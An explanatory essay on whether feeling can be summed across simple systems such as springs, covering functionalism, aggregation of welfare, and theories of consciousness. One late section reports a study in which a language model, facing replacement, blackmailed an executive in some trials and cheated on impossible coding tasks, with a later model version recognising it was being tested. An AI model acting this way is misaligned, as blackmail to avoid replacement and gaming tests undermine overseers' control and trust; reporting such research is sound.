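# Can feelings be summed across many simple systems? The spring argument and the aggregation of welfare

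## What is the spring argument, and what does each step assume?

The spring argument is an informal argument in the philosophy of mind and ethics. It combines a definition of feeling in terms of what a system does with the practice of adding up welfare. Its conclusion is that enough springs feel more than a human being and have the stronger claim on our concern. Most people will find that absurd, and the interesting question is which of the ideas behind it to reject. The version below is a reconstruction and has no single author.

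If someone pulls the end of a spring a distance x from its rest position, the spring pulls back with a force kx, where k measures its stiffness. This is Hooke's law, which dates from the 1660s. HiLobrow's *Laws of the Universe (6)* illustrates it with weights, where twice the weight stretches the spring twice as far. A spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, stretched by two centimetres, pulls back with two newtons, about the weight of a large apple. *Mass-Spring System and the Pollit-Bizzi Experiment* (Port, 2001) uses the example of a Slinky hanging from a hand. The Slinky settles where its pull balances gravity, and if someone displaces it and lets go, it swings about that position, at first by as much as the original displacement.

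People readily describe this behaviour in terms of wanting. Science-Education-Research, a website that collects anthropomorphisms in science writing, quotes the physics writer David Lindley on a violin string that "wants to go back to being a straight line". Lindley presumably did not mean this literally, but the spring argument begins with a theory of mind on which such descriptions should perhaps be taken literally.

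### The terms

"Feeling" here means any experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in the post *Consciousness* (2022), equates sentience with being able to feel anything, whether positive, negative or neutral. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, expresses the same idea with the standard phrase that there is "something it is like" to be a conscious creature. A subject is the single being that has a given experience, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. Chalmers also notes that some writers use "sentience" for mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without consciousness. A spring responds to a pull, so it may well be sentient in that weak sense, but this doesn't show that it has experiences. The spring argument needs a further premise linking response to experience.

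A functional definition of feeling identifies a feeling by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever the system is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) draws a comparison with mousetraps, since one might hold that anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap. Functionalism is the theory that all mental states can be defined this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplistic definition of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. The firing of certain nerve fibres might play that role in humans, but if some other process played it in a Martian made of silicon, the Martian would also be in pain by this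 definition. Much of functionalism's appeal is that it does not require a particular material, which is also why a steel spring can be considered as a candidate for feeling.

The remaining terms belong to ethics. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as dogs do on the usual view and cups do not. *Moral Status* ties moral status to having interests, which others can promote or set back, and uses this to explain why paintings and cars lack it. That explanation would need revising if each spring in a car felt a little. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well or badly only through its pleasures and pains. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, condenses this to "pleasure is the good". Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it, whatever welfare turns out to be. Aggregation means combining the gains and losses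 of different individuals into one overall judgement, most simply by adding them.

### The argument in seven steps

1. To feel is to perform a certain function.
2. A spring performs that function to some degree.
3. A spring therefore feels some positive amount.
4. Amounts of feeling add across systems.
5. Enough small amounts exceed any large amount.
6. Enough springs therefore feel more than one human.
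7. If only total feeling matters, the interests of those springs outweigh the human's.

Steps 3 and 6 follow from earlier steps, so the argument's assumptions are steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the condition at the start of step 7.

Suppose one human's feeling over a given minute counts as 1, and a stretched spring feels 10⁻¹⁵ of that, a millionth of a billionth. Then 10¹⁵ springs feel exactly as much as the human, and one more spring makes their total slightly larger. At a gram each, the springs would weigh a billion tonnes, and there would be about 125,000 of them for every person alive. The choice of 10⁻¹⁵ is arbitrary, because enough springs would exceed the human's total for any amount above zero. At 10⁻³⁰ each, it would take 10³⁰ + 1 springs.

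The closest published calculation to the spring argument concerns atoms. Brian Tomasik's essay *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*, published by Reducing Suffering, estimates that there are roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe and about 10¹⁰ humans on Earth. If an atom has even 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, the atoms together have as much as 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than the present human population. Tomasik adds that the comparison depends on the humans' condition, since a person in great pain counts for orders of magnitude more than a person with an itch. For springs too, "more than one human" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the human is feeling and for how long.

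### What the steps take for granted

A spring can perform the function in step 1 only if that function is very simple. The encyclopedia's sample definition of pain includes a belief and a desire, and a spring has neither. A definition that covers springs could be roughly that a system feels discomfort when it is away from a certain state and acts to return to it. For a spring, the stretch x is the departure from that state and the force kx is the response. A thermostat or a network of a few neurons would also meet this definition.

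The phrase "to some degree" in step 2 requires a further assumption, because textbook functionalism is all or nothing. On that view, a creature is in pain at a given time if and only if one of its states is playing the pain role at that time. To get degrees, one has to measure how well a system fits the role. Another essay on Reducing Suffering proposes something like this. Because it is often unclear which computation a physical system carries out, it suggests weighing the rival interpretations by their simplicity, their reliability and whether they would still hold if circumstances had been different.

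However, fitting a definition slightly is different from having a small amount of what it defines. A bucket that catches one mouse in a century is a very poor mousetrap, but a million of them would catch plenty of mice. A million doll's houses, each a very poor house, would still not shelter a family. The move from step 2 to step 3 assumes that feeling adds up the way caught mice do, which may be right, but functionalism alone does not settle it.

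Even if a spring does feel some amount, that amount could be measured by more than one physical quantity. The force of a stretched spring is kx, and the energy stored in it is ½kx², so doubling the stretch doubles the force and quadruples the energy. Matching the feeling of one spring stretched by two centimetres would take two similar springs stretched by one centimetre if feeling is proportional to force, and four if it is proportional to energy. Anyone who gives a figure such as 10⁻¹⁵ has implicitly chosen one of these scales, and none of the functional definitions mentioned so far determines which to use.

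Steps 1 to 6 concern how much a spring feels, but at step 7 a hedonist also needs to know whether the spring feels good or bad. Tomasik considers the idea that any net force on a particle shows it to be "dissatisfied with its current state", which would make a stretched spring unhappy until it reached its rest position. He also thinks that aversion and seeking should roughly balance across physics, at least before further evidence comes in. If moving towards rest feels good and moving away feels equally bad, a frictionless spring's pleasures and pains cancel, because it spends half of each swing moving towards rest and half moving away. Multiplying that zero by 10¹⁵ still gives zero, so the argument needs springs that feel more pleasure than pain, or more pain than pleasure.

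Step 5 looks like plain arithmetic, and for equal amounts it is, provided that ordinary numbers measure feeling at all. Philosophers call the idea Archimedean: enough copies of any positive amount, however small, exceed any given larger amount. The word "copies" matters. Suppose the first spring feels 10⁻¹⁵, the next feels half as much, the one after that half as much again, and so on without end. Every spring feels something, yet the total

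10⁻¹⁵ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …)

never exceeds 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no number of springs gets anywhere near the human. A common minimum rules this out. If every spring feels at least some fixed amount m, then N springs feel at least N × m, and any N greater than 1/m is enough. (Amounts that shrink slowly enough can manage without a minimum. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does grow past every limit, though springs on that pattern, starting from 10⁻¹⁵, would need to number about e raised to the power 10¹⁵.) A defender of the argument can simply specify identical springs, each stretched by the same distance. If function alone fixes feeling, springs that function identically feel identically, and step 5 has the equal amounts it needs.

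### Two meanings of "together"

The claim that the springs together feel more than a human does has two readings. On the first, the springs make up one large subject whose experience is more intense or richer than a human's. On the second, there are very many subjects, each with a minute experience, and the sum of these experiences is greater than the human's. No subject needs to feel much for the second reading to be true, just as a thousand people can carry a tonne between them with only one kilogram each.

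Steps 1 to 5 support only the claim about a sum. Adding the numbers for separate springs does not create a being that has the total, and springs in a heap are no more connected than bags carried by different people. To show that the springs form a single large subject, the argument would need a further premise about when parts make up one mind. The essay *On Moral Scaling Laws* similarly treats the moral importance of ten people who do not interact as the sum of their individual importance, but questions whether a human brain works this way, because its components depend on one another.

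One can hold both views at once. Tomasik suggests that, without a better method, one might value A, B and C separately and also value the system that emerges from their collective behaviour. A mattress would then contribute the feelings of each spring plus any feelings of the mattress as a whole. This makes the total larger still, but it requires deciding which groupings count as systems.

The difference matters because much of the argument's shock comes from picturing one enormous sufferer. Without that picture, there is a set of beings, none in a worse state than a single stretched spring, and the claim that together they outweigh a human depends entirely on step 7.

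### From feeling to what matters

The condition in step 7, that only total feeling matters, combines several doctrines. Hedonism is the view that only feeling affects welfare, and welfarism is the view that only welfare affects the value of an outcome. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* lists two more of them. Impartiality is the view that a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is. Without it, one could give a spring's feeling less weight because it belongs to a spring. Aggregationism is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains.

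Someone could therefore accept every step up to 6, and accept that springs have moral status, without putting them ahead of the human. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts two views of what moral status involves. For utilitarians, a being's moral status means that its interests count in calculating what would be best overall. For their opponents, it gives others reasons to act for the being's sake that come before any such calculation and can conflict with it. On many versions of this second view, beings with full moral status, including ordinary adult humans, are strongly protected against interference, even when it would benefit other creatures that matter. Very large numbers may override this protection, so 10¹⁵ springs might still be a problem, but their total no longer automatically decides the question.

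A well-known puzzle isolates this half of the argument. *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* discusses the choice between fifty years of torture for one person and a dust speck in the eye of each of a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Nobody doubts that people with dust in their eyes feel something, so the puzzle leaves out steps 1 to 3 and keeps the adding, the large number and the trade-off. Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh a large population of excellent ones, has much the same structure but adds up whole lives. Denying that springs feel therefore stops the spring argument but doesn't resolve these cases.

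### What a reductio proves

In a reductio ad absurdum, one derives an absurd conclusion from a set of premises to show that at least one of them is false, without identifying which. Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, published a reductio with a similar structure about machine consciousness in the journal *Minds & Machines*. He concludes that either it is a mistake to hope that running the right program could make a computer conscious, or panpsychism is true, meaning that the elements of the physical universe are each conscious.

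Anyone who finds the conclusion less absurd than denying the premises can accept the conclusion, as Tomasik does for atoms. He quotes the philosopher Keith Ward, who said that if people were only very complicated physical mechanisms, he would respect them no more than atoms. Ward takes this as a reason to think that people are something more. Tomasik agrees that the two cases are linked, but he accepts that people are physical mechanisms and so extends a very small amount of concern to atoms. In his words, "Ward's modus tollens is my modus ponens". However, he also calls the summing of separate parts "ultimately" misguided, since the universe is one whole, and he reserves only about a quarter of his effort for his most speculative concerns, including physics.

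Most people will want to reject some part of the argument, but slight doubt about every assumption is not enough to make the conclusion unlikely. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each of the five main assumptions (steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the condition in step 7), and who treats them as independent, should be about 59 per cent confident that the springs outweigh the human. With equal doubt about all five, confidence in each would have to fall to about 40 per cent to bring that figure down to 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks the conclusion is very unlikely must therefore think either that one assumption is badly wrong or that several are doubtful.

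One can reject the argument's ethical assumptions by denying that only total feeling matters, or that a sum that no subject feels has any importance. One can also reject step 5, read as a claim about value, and hold that some amount of human experience is better or worse than any amount of what a spring has, a relation known as lexical superiority. Against the middle steps, one can deny that feeling comes in amounts as small as 10⁻¹⁵, or that amounts belonging to different subjects lie on one scale and can be added.

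The other candidates concern the definition of feeling. Harnad rejects the functional approach altogether. In *Feeling vs. Functing* (2025), he writes that it is still unclear how feedback loops and adaptive control could explain feeling at all. A less drastic option is to keep functionalism but require a richer function. *Morality without Consciousness*, an essay that bases moral obligation on preferences instead of experience, faced a similar problem to the spring argument because its loose definition of preference appeared to cover a rotating fan. Its author concedes that the difficulty needs an answer, and in a later comment leans towards requiring that the entity have a model of the world.

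Any such requirement needs evidence, and in *An excessively simple theory of pain* (2017), the philosopher Alexander Pruss shows why that evidence is hard to find. He considers the theory that pain occurs when something triggers a damage detector linked to aversive behaviour. The theory arguably fits every real case of pain, but it also implies that plants feel pain, as does a program that moves data away from the failing parts of a hard drive. Refuting it requires cases where the theory predicts pain but pain is definitely absent. Pruss argues that one's own experience is weaker evidence of such cases than it seems. Some of my cells are surely being damaged now, and my body is responding, yet I feel nothing. But if the theory were true, the pain could belong to a second subject in and around those cells, or to a part of my consciousness cut off from the part that speaks, and I couldn't report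 it either way. Pruss concludes that the best evidence against the theory is the intuition that plants are not conscious, and he wonders whether someone who thinks only the natural world exists has any reason to trust that intuition.

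## Does a spring meet any functional definition of feeling?

A spring performs the function in step 1 only under the weakest of four definitions, on which to feel is to return to a resting state after a disturbance. A stricter definition requires negative feedback, with a sensor, a set point and a corrective action. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms requires a system that regulates several needs, ranks them and uses learned predictions to help meet them. The philosopher David Lewis defined a feeling by its full causal role among beliefs, desires and other mental states.

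| Definition | Spring | Thermostat and heater | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a resting state | Yes | Roughly, since the room hovers around the setting | Yes, for example in body temperature |
| Negative feedback | No, though the equation can look the same | Yes | Yes |
| Learned, ranked regulation of needs | No | No | Yes |
| Full causal role | No | No | Depends on how much belief the role includes |

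### Returning to rest

A spring shares the thinnest property with a marble in a bowl, a compass needle and a hanging lamp. In fact almost anything in stable equilibrium behaves like a spring when the disturbance is small. Near the bottom x₀ of a smooth energy well, the energy is approximately

V(x) ≈ V(x₀) + ½k(x − x₀)²

where k is the curvature of the well. The force is then about −k(x − x₀), which is Hooke's law again. A one-gram steel spring contains roughly 10²² atoms, each held near a resting position of its own by its neighbours, so anyone who accepts this definition has far more candidates for feeling than the spring argument needs.

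Physicists already call this property stability, and nothing about stability suggests experience. Taken strictly, the definition even excludes a frictionless spring, which passes through its rest position at top speed and never stays there. Friction brings a real spring to rest, and it would be odd if whether the spring felt anything depended on friction.

### What a thermostat has and a spring lacks

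The best-known account of feedback came from a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

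*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo meets all three conditions. A clock is active but has no final condition to reach. A frog striking at a fly has a goal but moves too fast to correct its strike by sight.

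The paper does not mention springs. A spring that someone pulls and releases looks passive, since all the energy in its motion came from the pull. A spring wound up yesterday is harder to classify, because under the scheme active objects can store energy from an earlier input. Either way, a spring receives no signals from its goal. A motor that pushes a cart back towards a mark, with a force proportional to the distance, needs something to measure that distance. A spring needs no such sensor but would move the cart in exactly the same way, so the difference may not show in the equation of motion.

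A thermostat has separate parts for separate jobs: a metal strip that bends as the room warms, a dial that fixes the setting, and a switch that controls a heater with its own fuel supply. One part can therefore go wrong while the others work. If someone holds a match to the strip, the heater switches off even in a freezing room. A spring can't fail this way, because its stretch is both the error and the only thing that registers the error. Someone can also turn the thermostat's dial without touching the heater, whereas a spring's rest length is just the length at which its internal forces cancel.

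The separate fuel supply also matters because it lets a machine's swings grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, gets a stronger correction, overshoots further the other way and eventually misses altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. A spring released from rest and left alone never swings further than its starting displacement, because its only energy is what someone put in.

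A thermostat therefore has a purpose in the 1943 sense, and a spring does not. But that sense concerns only behaviour, so it applies to a torpedo whether or not the torpedo feels anything.

People also run many feedback loops without suffering. Someone walking along a path keeps drifting slightly and correcting course, and can learn from the corrections, but doesn't suffer at each error. Suffering varies for reasons that have little to do with the size of an error. A constant pain is worse when one pays attention to it, and a pain taken as a sign of healing is easier to bear than a similar pain taken as a sign of harm.

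This does not quite refute the feedback definition. Pruss's point about damaged cells also applies here, since the walking loop might have a feeling that never reaches the part of the person that speaks. But a defender who says this has to accept that every walker contains several hidden feelings, and still has to explain why the feelings people do report depend so much on attention and belief.

### Chalmers on the thermostat

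Chalmers makes the best case for taking the thermostat seriously in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd, a philosopher, had used small artificial neural networks as models of consciousness, and Chalmers asks why anyone should stop at a small network. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and one can interpret it as representing the difference between hot and cold.

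He then looks for a requirement that would exclude it. Requiring the ability to report experiences is too strict, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too strict, since a person can experience the edges of the visual field without thinking about them. Appealing to complexity isn't enough by itself. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it, and anyone who says that consciousness requires complexity must likewise say what the complexity is for. In human colour vision, it seems essential to Chalmers that the brain makes certain discriminations and makes the information available for controlling behaviour, but very simple systems can do that too.

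He concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. In another remark, quoted in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, he says that anyone who finds the idea crazy needs to explain why. According to the same work, he adds that if thermostats have experience, experience is probably everywhere, because there is information wherever there is causal interaction, even in a rock that expands and contracts. A spring would clearly qualify on that view. It fits the criterion drawn from colour vision less well, because it has no other parts that could use its information.

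Still, Chalmers does not support step 1. He thinks that models of processing explain abilities but not experience, and that a more complex model would give only "more of the same". If he is right, a thermostat might feel something, but feeling would not consist in performing the function.

### Ranked needs

*Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) bases its theory on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as blood oxygen within limits it can survive. On this theory, a growing deviation from the preferred state feels unpleasant and a shrinking one feels pleasant. This closely resembles the suggestion that a spring feels bad moving away from rest and good moving back.

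Solms says that not all organisms, "let alone all homeostats", have what feeling requires. A system with a single error signal, such as domestic heating, can easily correct it automatically. Animals have many needs, and Solms argues that they cannot reduce these to a common measure. A creature with 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness does not have 14/20 of total need, because if it acted on that total it might fall asleep when it should run. The brain therefore treats its needs as separate categories, which is how Solms explains why thirst feels different from fear. It also ranks them according to the circumstances. The animal feels the need that ranks highest and makes choices about it, while automatic processes handle the rest.

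Breathing, for example, usually regulates blood gases without any awareness. But in a room full of carbon dioxide, a person has no ready-made response and has to find a way out. The feeling of suffocation gets stronger as they go the wrong way and weaker as they go the right way. For Solms, the purpose of feeling is to let an organism choose what to do when its existing predictions don't cover the situation.

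His evidence comes mainly from the upper brainstem. Damage to two cubic millimetres of tissue there reliably abolishes consciousness, while children born without a cortex still show appropriate emotional responses. Electrical stimulation of the area has produced sudden suicidal depression in psychiatrically healthy patients. This supports a link between feeling and the regulation of needs in humans, but it doesn't show that such regulation is enough for feeling in anything else.

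A spring falls far short of this definition. A weight held by two springs at right angles moves in the direction of their combined force. Even if each pull counted as a need, the two would simply be added together, which Solms says animals can't do with their needs. A spring also doesn't need to return to rest to survive. It can stay stretched within its elastic range for a year and still be a spring, whereas an animal without oxygen dies within minutes. A thermostat has a sensor and a set point, but it has only one need to regulate, it makes no learned predictions, and a cold house doesn't harm it.

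A robot vacuum cleaner is a harder case. Some learn a floor plan and stop cleaning to recharge when the battery runs low, so they use a simple model of their surroundings and rank two needs. They lack much of what Solms describes, including flexible choice in unfamiliar situations, but engineers could add a good deal of it.

The theory is weak here because a program can store hunger and fear as different categories without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling either. Solms asks how one could have a feeling without feeling it. One couldn't, but that doesn't show that ranked needs are feelings, which is the point in dispute. Harnad would say that Solms has explained how a system chooses without explaining feeling.

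### A place among other mental states

Lewis's definition starts from a whole theory of the mind. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block explains the method with a toy theory. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Block then replaces the two mental words with variables:

x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

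The words "pain" and "worry" no longer appear on the right-hand side, so the definition isn't circular. Lewis applies the method to all our common-sense beliefs about the mind, defining all the mental terms at once. Block points out that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that satisfied the toy version but felt no pain. Functionalists reply that a much richer theory would avoid such counterexamples.

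The toy version excludes springs only because they have no skin, voice or brow. These are poor reasons, since an octopus has no brow either and may still feel pain. If the definition allows any disturbance and any two outputs, an old mattress spring satisfies it, with compression as pain and rebound as worry. A sleeper's weight compresses the spring, which makes it creak and, once the sleeper gets up, rebound. The rebound then makes the sheet twitch.

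The main reason springs don't qualify is that they have no states that combine the way beliefs and desires do. A desire for water does not cause an animal to turn left unless it also has something like a belief that the water is on the left. If a thirsty rat learns that the water has moved to the right, it turns right, although its thirst is the same. A spring pulls with the same force at a given stretch however it got there. A thermostat comes slightly closer because it has one bit of memory, though that is still far from a belief. If it switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, then at 20 the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. Block's example of a Coke machine has about as much memory, since it "remembers" whether someone has already put in a nickel, and he says that no functionalist would claim that it desires anything.

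Functionalists disagree about how much the steps between input and output matter. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* classes Lewis as an input-output functionalist, who holds that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain has the same mental properties, whatever its internal wiring. Mainstream functionalists also require the right internal organisation. A spring falls far short on both views.

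Animals might also fail such a demanding definition. The encyclopedia's sample definition of pain includes a belief that a fish or a newborn baby may well not have. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults. His main example of excessive liberalism involves a nation of people running the program of a single brain, which bears more on how to count subjects than on springs.

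### Theories that a few neurons satisfy

Scientific theories of consciousness may not set richer conditions than those a thermostat meets. In *Consciousness & the Small Network Argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue that existing models are incomplete for almost exactly the reason that worries Chalmers. They take whatever feature a theory treats as the mark of consciousness and look for a very small network that has it.

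Three interconnected neurons are enough for consciousness if the criterion is neurons firing in synchrony, and two are enough if it is a link between perception and action. Herzog and colleagues describe a thermostat as a two-neuron network of this kind, in which a sensory neuron connects to an output neuron that controls the heater switch. Anyone who doesn't want to call these networks conscious has to add another criterion.

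The obvious additions need only a few neurons. A neuron that excites itself can stay active after its input has gone, which is a memory for one item. Two neurons that inhibit each other let the stronger of two inputs win, which is a crude form of attention. A connection that strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together is a form of learning. The whole network needs eight neurons: three that are synchronised, one for memory, two for attention, one sensor and one output. In a commentary published the same year, Taylor wrote that a model becomes suspect at a size of around 10 to 100 neurons, and called it disturbing that so many models failed. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and nobody knows whether it feels anything.

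One reply is that these theories were never meant to apply to isolated networks. They describe what separates conscious from unconscious processing in a working brain, and other parts of the brain may be necessary too. Solms, for example, thinks the cortex supports consciousness only when the brainstem enables it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theories less useful for judging whether springs feel, because if synchrony matters only in an otherwise suitable brain, we also need an account of what makes a brain suitable.

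Another reply is to accept that the small networks have some experience, as supporters of integrated information theory do for certain simple systems. A third is to say that size itself matters, but Chalmers's point about complexity applies again, since having many neurons must make some further difference. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later included the small network argument in a checklist for theories of consciousness in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*.

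### Can a rock run any program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more radical objection that threatens even the richest functional definitions. Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton passes through states A, B, A, B in four seconds. Over the same four seconds, a rock passes through four different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, because it exchanges heat with the air and light falls on it. If "A" means r₁ or r₃, and "B" means r₂ or r₄, the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. With a long enough list of physical states, the rock can be matched in the same way to the sequence of states of a person in pain. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was, under some interpretation, running the WordStar word processor.

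If Putnam's argument is right, a spring performs every function, including Lewis's, and functionalism gives no way to distinguish it from a human being. Chalmers replies that a program specifies what follows each state for every possible input, so a system that implements the program must be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never received. Had the air been slightly warmer, the rock would have gone into some fifth state that doesn't correspond to any state of the program under Putnam's scheme.

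This condition is not enough on its own. Chalmers showed that an object containing a clock and a record of its inputs could satisfy it for any simple automaton, so he also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. Bishop objects to the whole approach. If an engineer deletes a branch of a robot's program that the robot's actual inputs never reach, everything that happens in the robot stays the same, but on Chalmers's view the deletion might change what the robot experiences. This implication is strange, though perhaps less strange than the claim that a rock is in agony.

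Chalmers's reply does not exclude springs from the thin definitions, because a spring's tendency to return to rest, unlike the rock's supposed pain, also holds for pulls that never happen. For example, a spring stretched by one centimetre would have pulled back three times as hard if stretched by three centimetres.

### The functionalist's dilemma

A functionalist can therefore adopt a thin definition of feeling and accept that springs, or at least thermostats, meet it. A functionalist who adopts a richer definition must justify each extra condition. It is not enough that humans satisfy the condition, because humans also have kidneys, and hardly anyone thinks a kidney is part of what it is to feel.

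Tomasik accepts the thin definition and its consequences. He thinks that consciousness is "up to us to define", as life is, because both words refer loosely to collections of processes. He also holds that every physical process is a computation, and that different kinds of computation are different kinds of consciousness. He can still give different interpretations of a rock different weights. Under his simplicity weighting, an interpretation that takes K bits to specify could get a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. Interpreting the rock as a person in pain requires an enormous list of arbitrary assignments, so that interpretation gets almost no weight. "Returns when pulled" is very short, so the same rule gives the spring's function a high weight. Tomasik allows that simple computations might even dominate the moral total.

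In *Against Functionalism*, Johnson (2017), of the Qualia Research Institute, criticises this approach. He argues that if there is no fact about what suffering is, people who disagree about it have no way to settle their dispute. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also takes a computational view of the mind, is confident that they don't suffer at all. Johnson thinks a theory of consciousness should be able to decide between them. He also gives the example of shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some interpretation, the kernels have simulated someone being tortured, and he says a computationalist has no clear answer to whether this person was tortured.

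Weighting interpretations by simplicity gives Tomasik an answer about the popcorn, but the weights are still a matter of personal choice. Max Daniel, then director of the Foundational Research Institute, which Johnson was criticising, replied instead that the word "table" is also vague, yet people manage to talk about tables. That seems fair for most purposes, because most decisions don't depend on borderline cases, but the spring argument does, so Johnson's objection is most serious there. If one person gives a spring a score of zero and another gives it 10⁻¹⁵, their totals for 10¹⁶ springs differ by the equivalent of ten human beings.

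Comparing conscious and unconscious processes within a single brain may be the best way to find a richer definition. Ordinary breathing and the struggle to escape suffocation both regulate blood gases in humans, so being human does not explain the difference between them. If conscious cases regularly involve competing needs and uncertain choices, and unconscious ones do not, that is some reason to include those conditions in the definition and to leave out skin and brows, which are present in both. However, this method depends on what people can report, so it may identify the conditions for noticing a feeling instead of the conditions for having one. Still, it offers a reason to exclude springs that doesn't depend on how little they resemble us.

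### Testing for a functional emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for something like an emotional function in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a program that produces text. They had it write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the program's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They called the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

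The patterns responded to meaning as well as to wording. When a user claimed to feel great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" pattern was stronger for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged. The researchers also had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" pattern more strongly (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

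They then strengthened or weakened the patterns, which they call steering. In one test, the model was acting as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and weakening "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. This test used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when "desperate" was strongly weakened and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly strengthened. In one example of such cheating, the model's text showed no sign of desperation.

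Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern reduced blackmail, so valence alone does not explain the effect. The patterns mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and they worked the same way for the model, the user and fictional characters, which makes them unlike a lasting mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions". They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not infer that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether a machine could. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

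The steering results are the strongest evidence, because detecting an emotion in a system's internal activity shows little more than that the system has information about words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story-writing procedure using only averages of ordinary word vectors, which record what words tend to appear together. These averages identified 27 emotions in a separate collection of texts with average scores of 0.79 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the activity and seeing the behaviour change is better evidence that the activity has a causal role in behaviour, but Lewis and Solms both require more than that.

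In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say it is also less than an emotion. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and they find no comparable reorganisation in the model. They don't require a body or conscious feeling for an emotion, and they would attribute fear to a group of people whose attention collectively narrows towards a threat.

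An ideal spring fails their test because its force is proportional to its stretch, so an extra centimetre adds the same force however far it is already stretched. But many real springs stiffen as they stretch. If the force is kx + cx³, with c positive, a small further pull d adds about (k + 3cx²)d, so a spring that is already stretched reacts more strongly to the next pull. To exclude these stiffening springs, Goldenberg and Gross need their further requirement that the change be sustained and affect several systems at once. They argue for that requirement mostly from what emotions do in people and other animals.

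## Would the problem disappear if moral status rested on desires or agency instead?

Basing moral status on preferences instead of feelings excludes springs only if having a preference requires more than tending towards a state. But a functionalist could add the same extra conditions to a definition of feeling. Philosophers still have reasons for switching to preferences that are unrelated to springs.

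The main argument comes from the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Wanting does not seem to require consciousness at every moment. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) gives the example of a holiday in the Seychelles, which he has wanted all along but seldom thinks about. If a being with no consciousness at all can want things, then it can be better or worse off, and anything that can be better or worse off plausibly has moral status. Mogensen finds this argument in the work of Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford, who both accept its conclusion.

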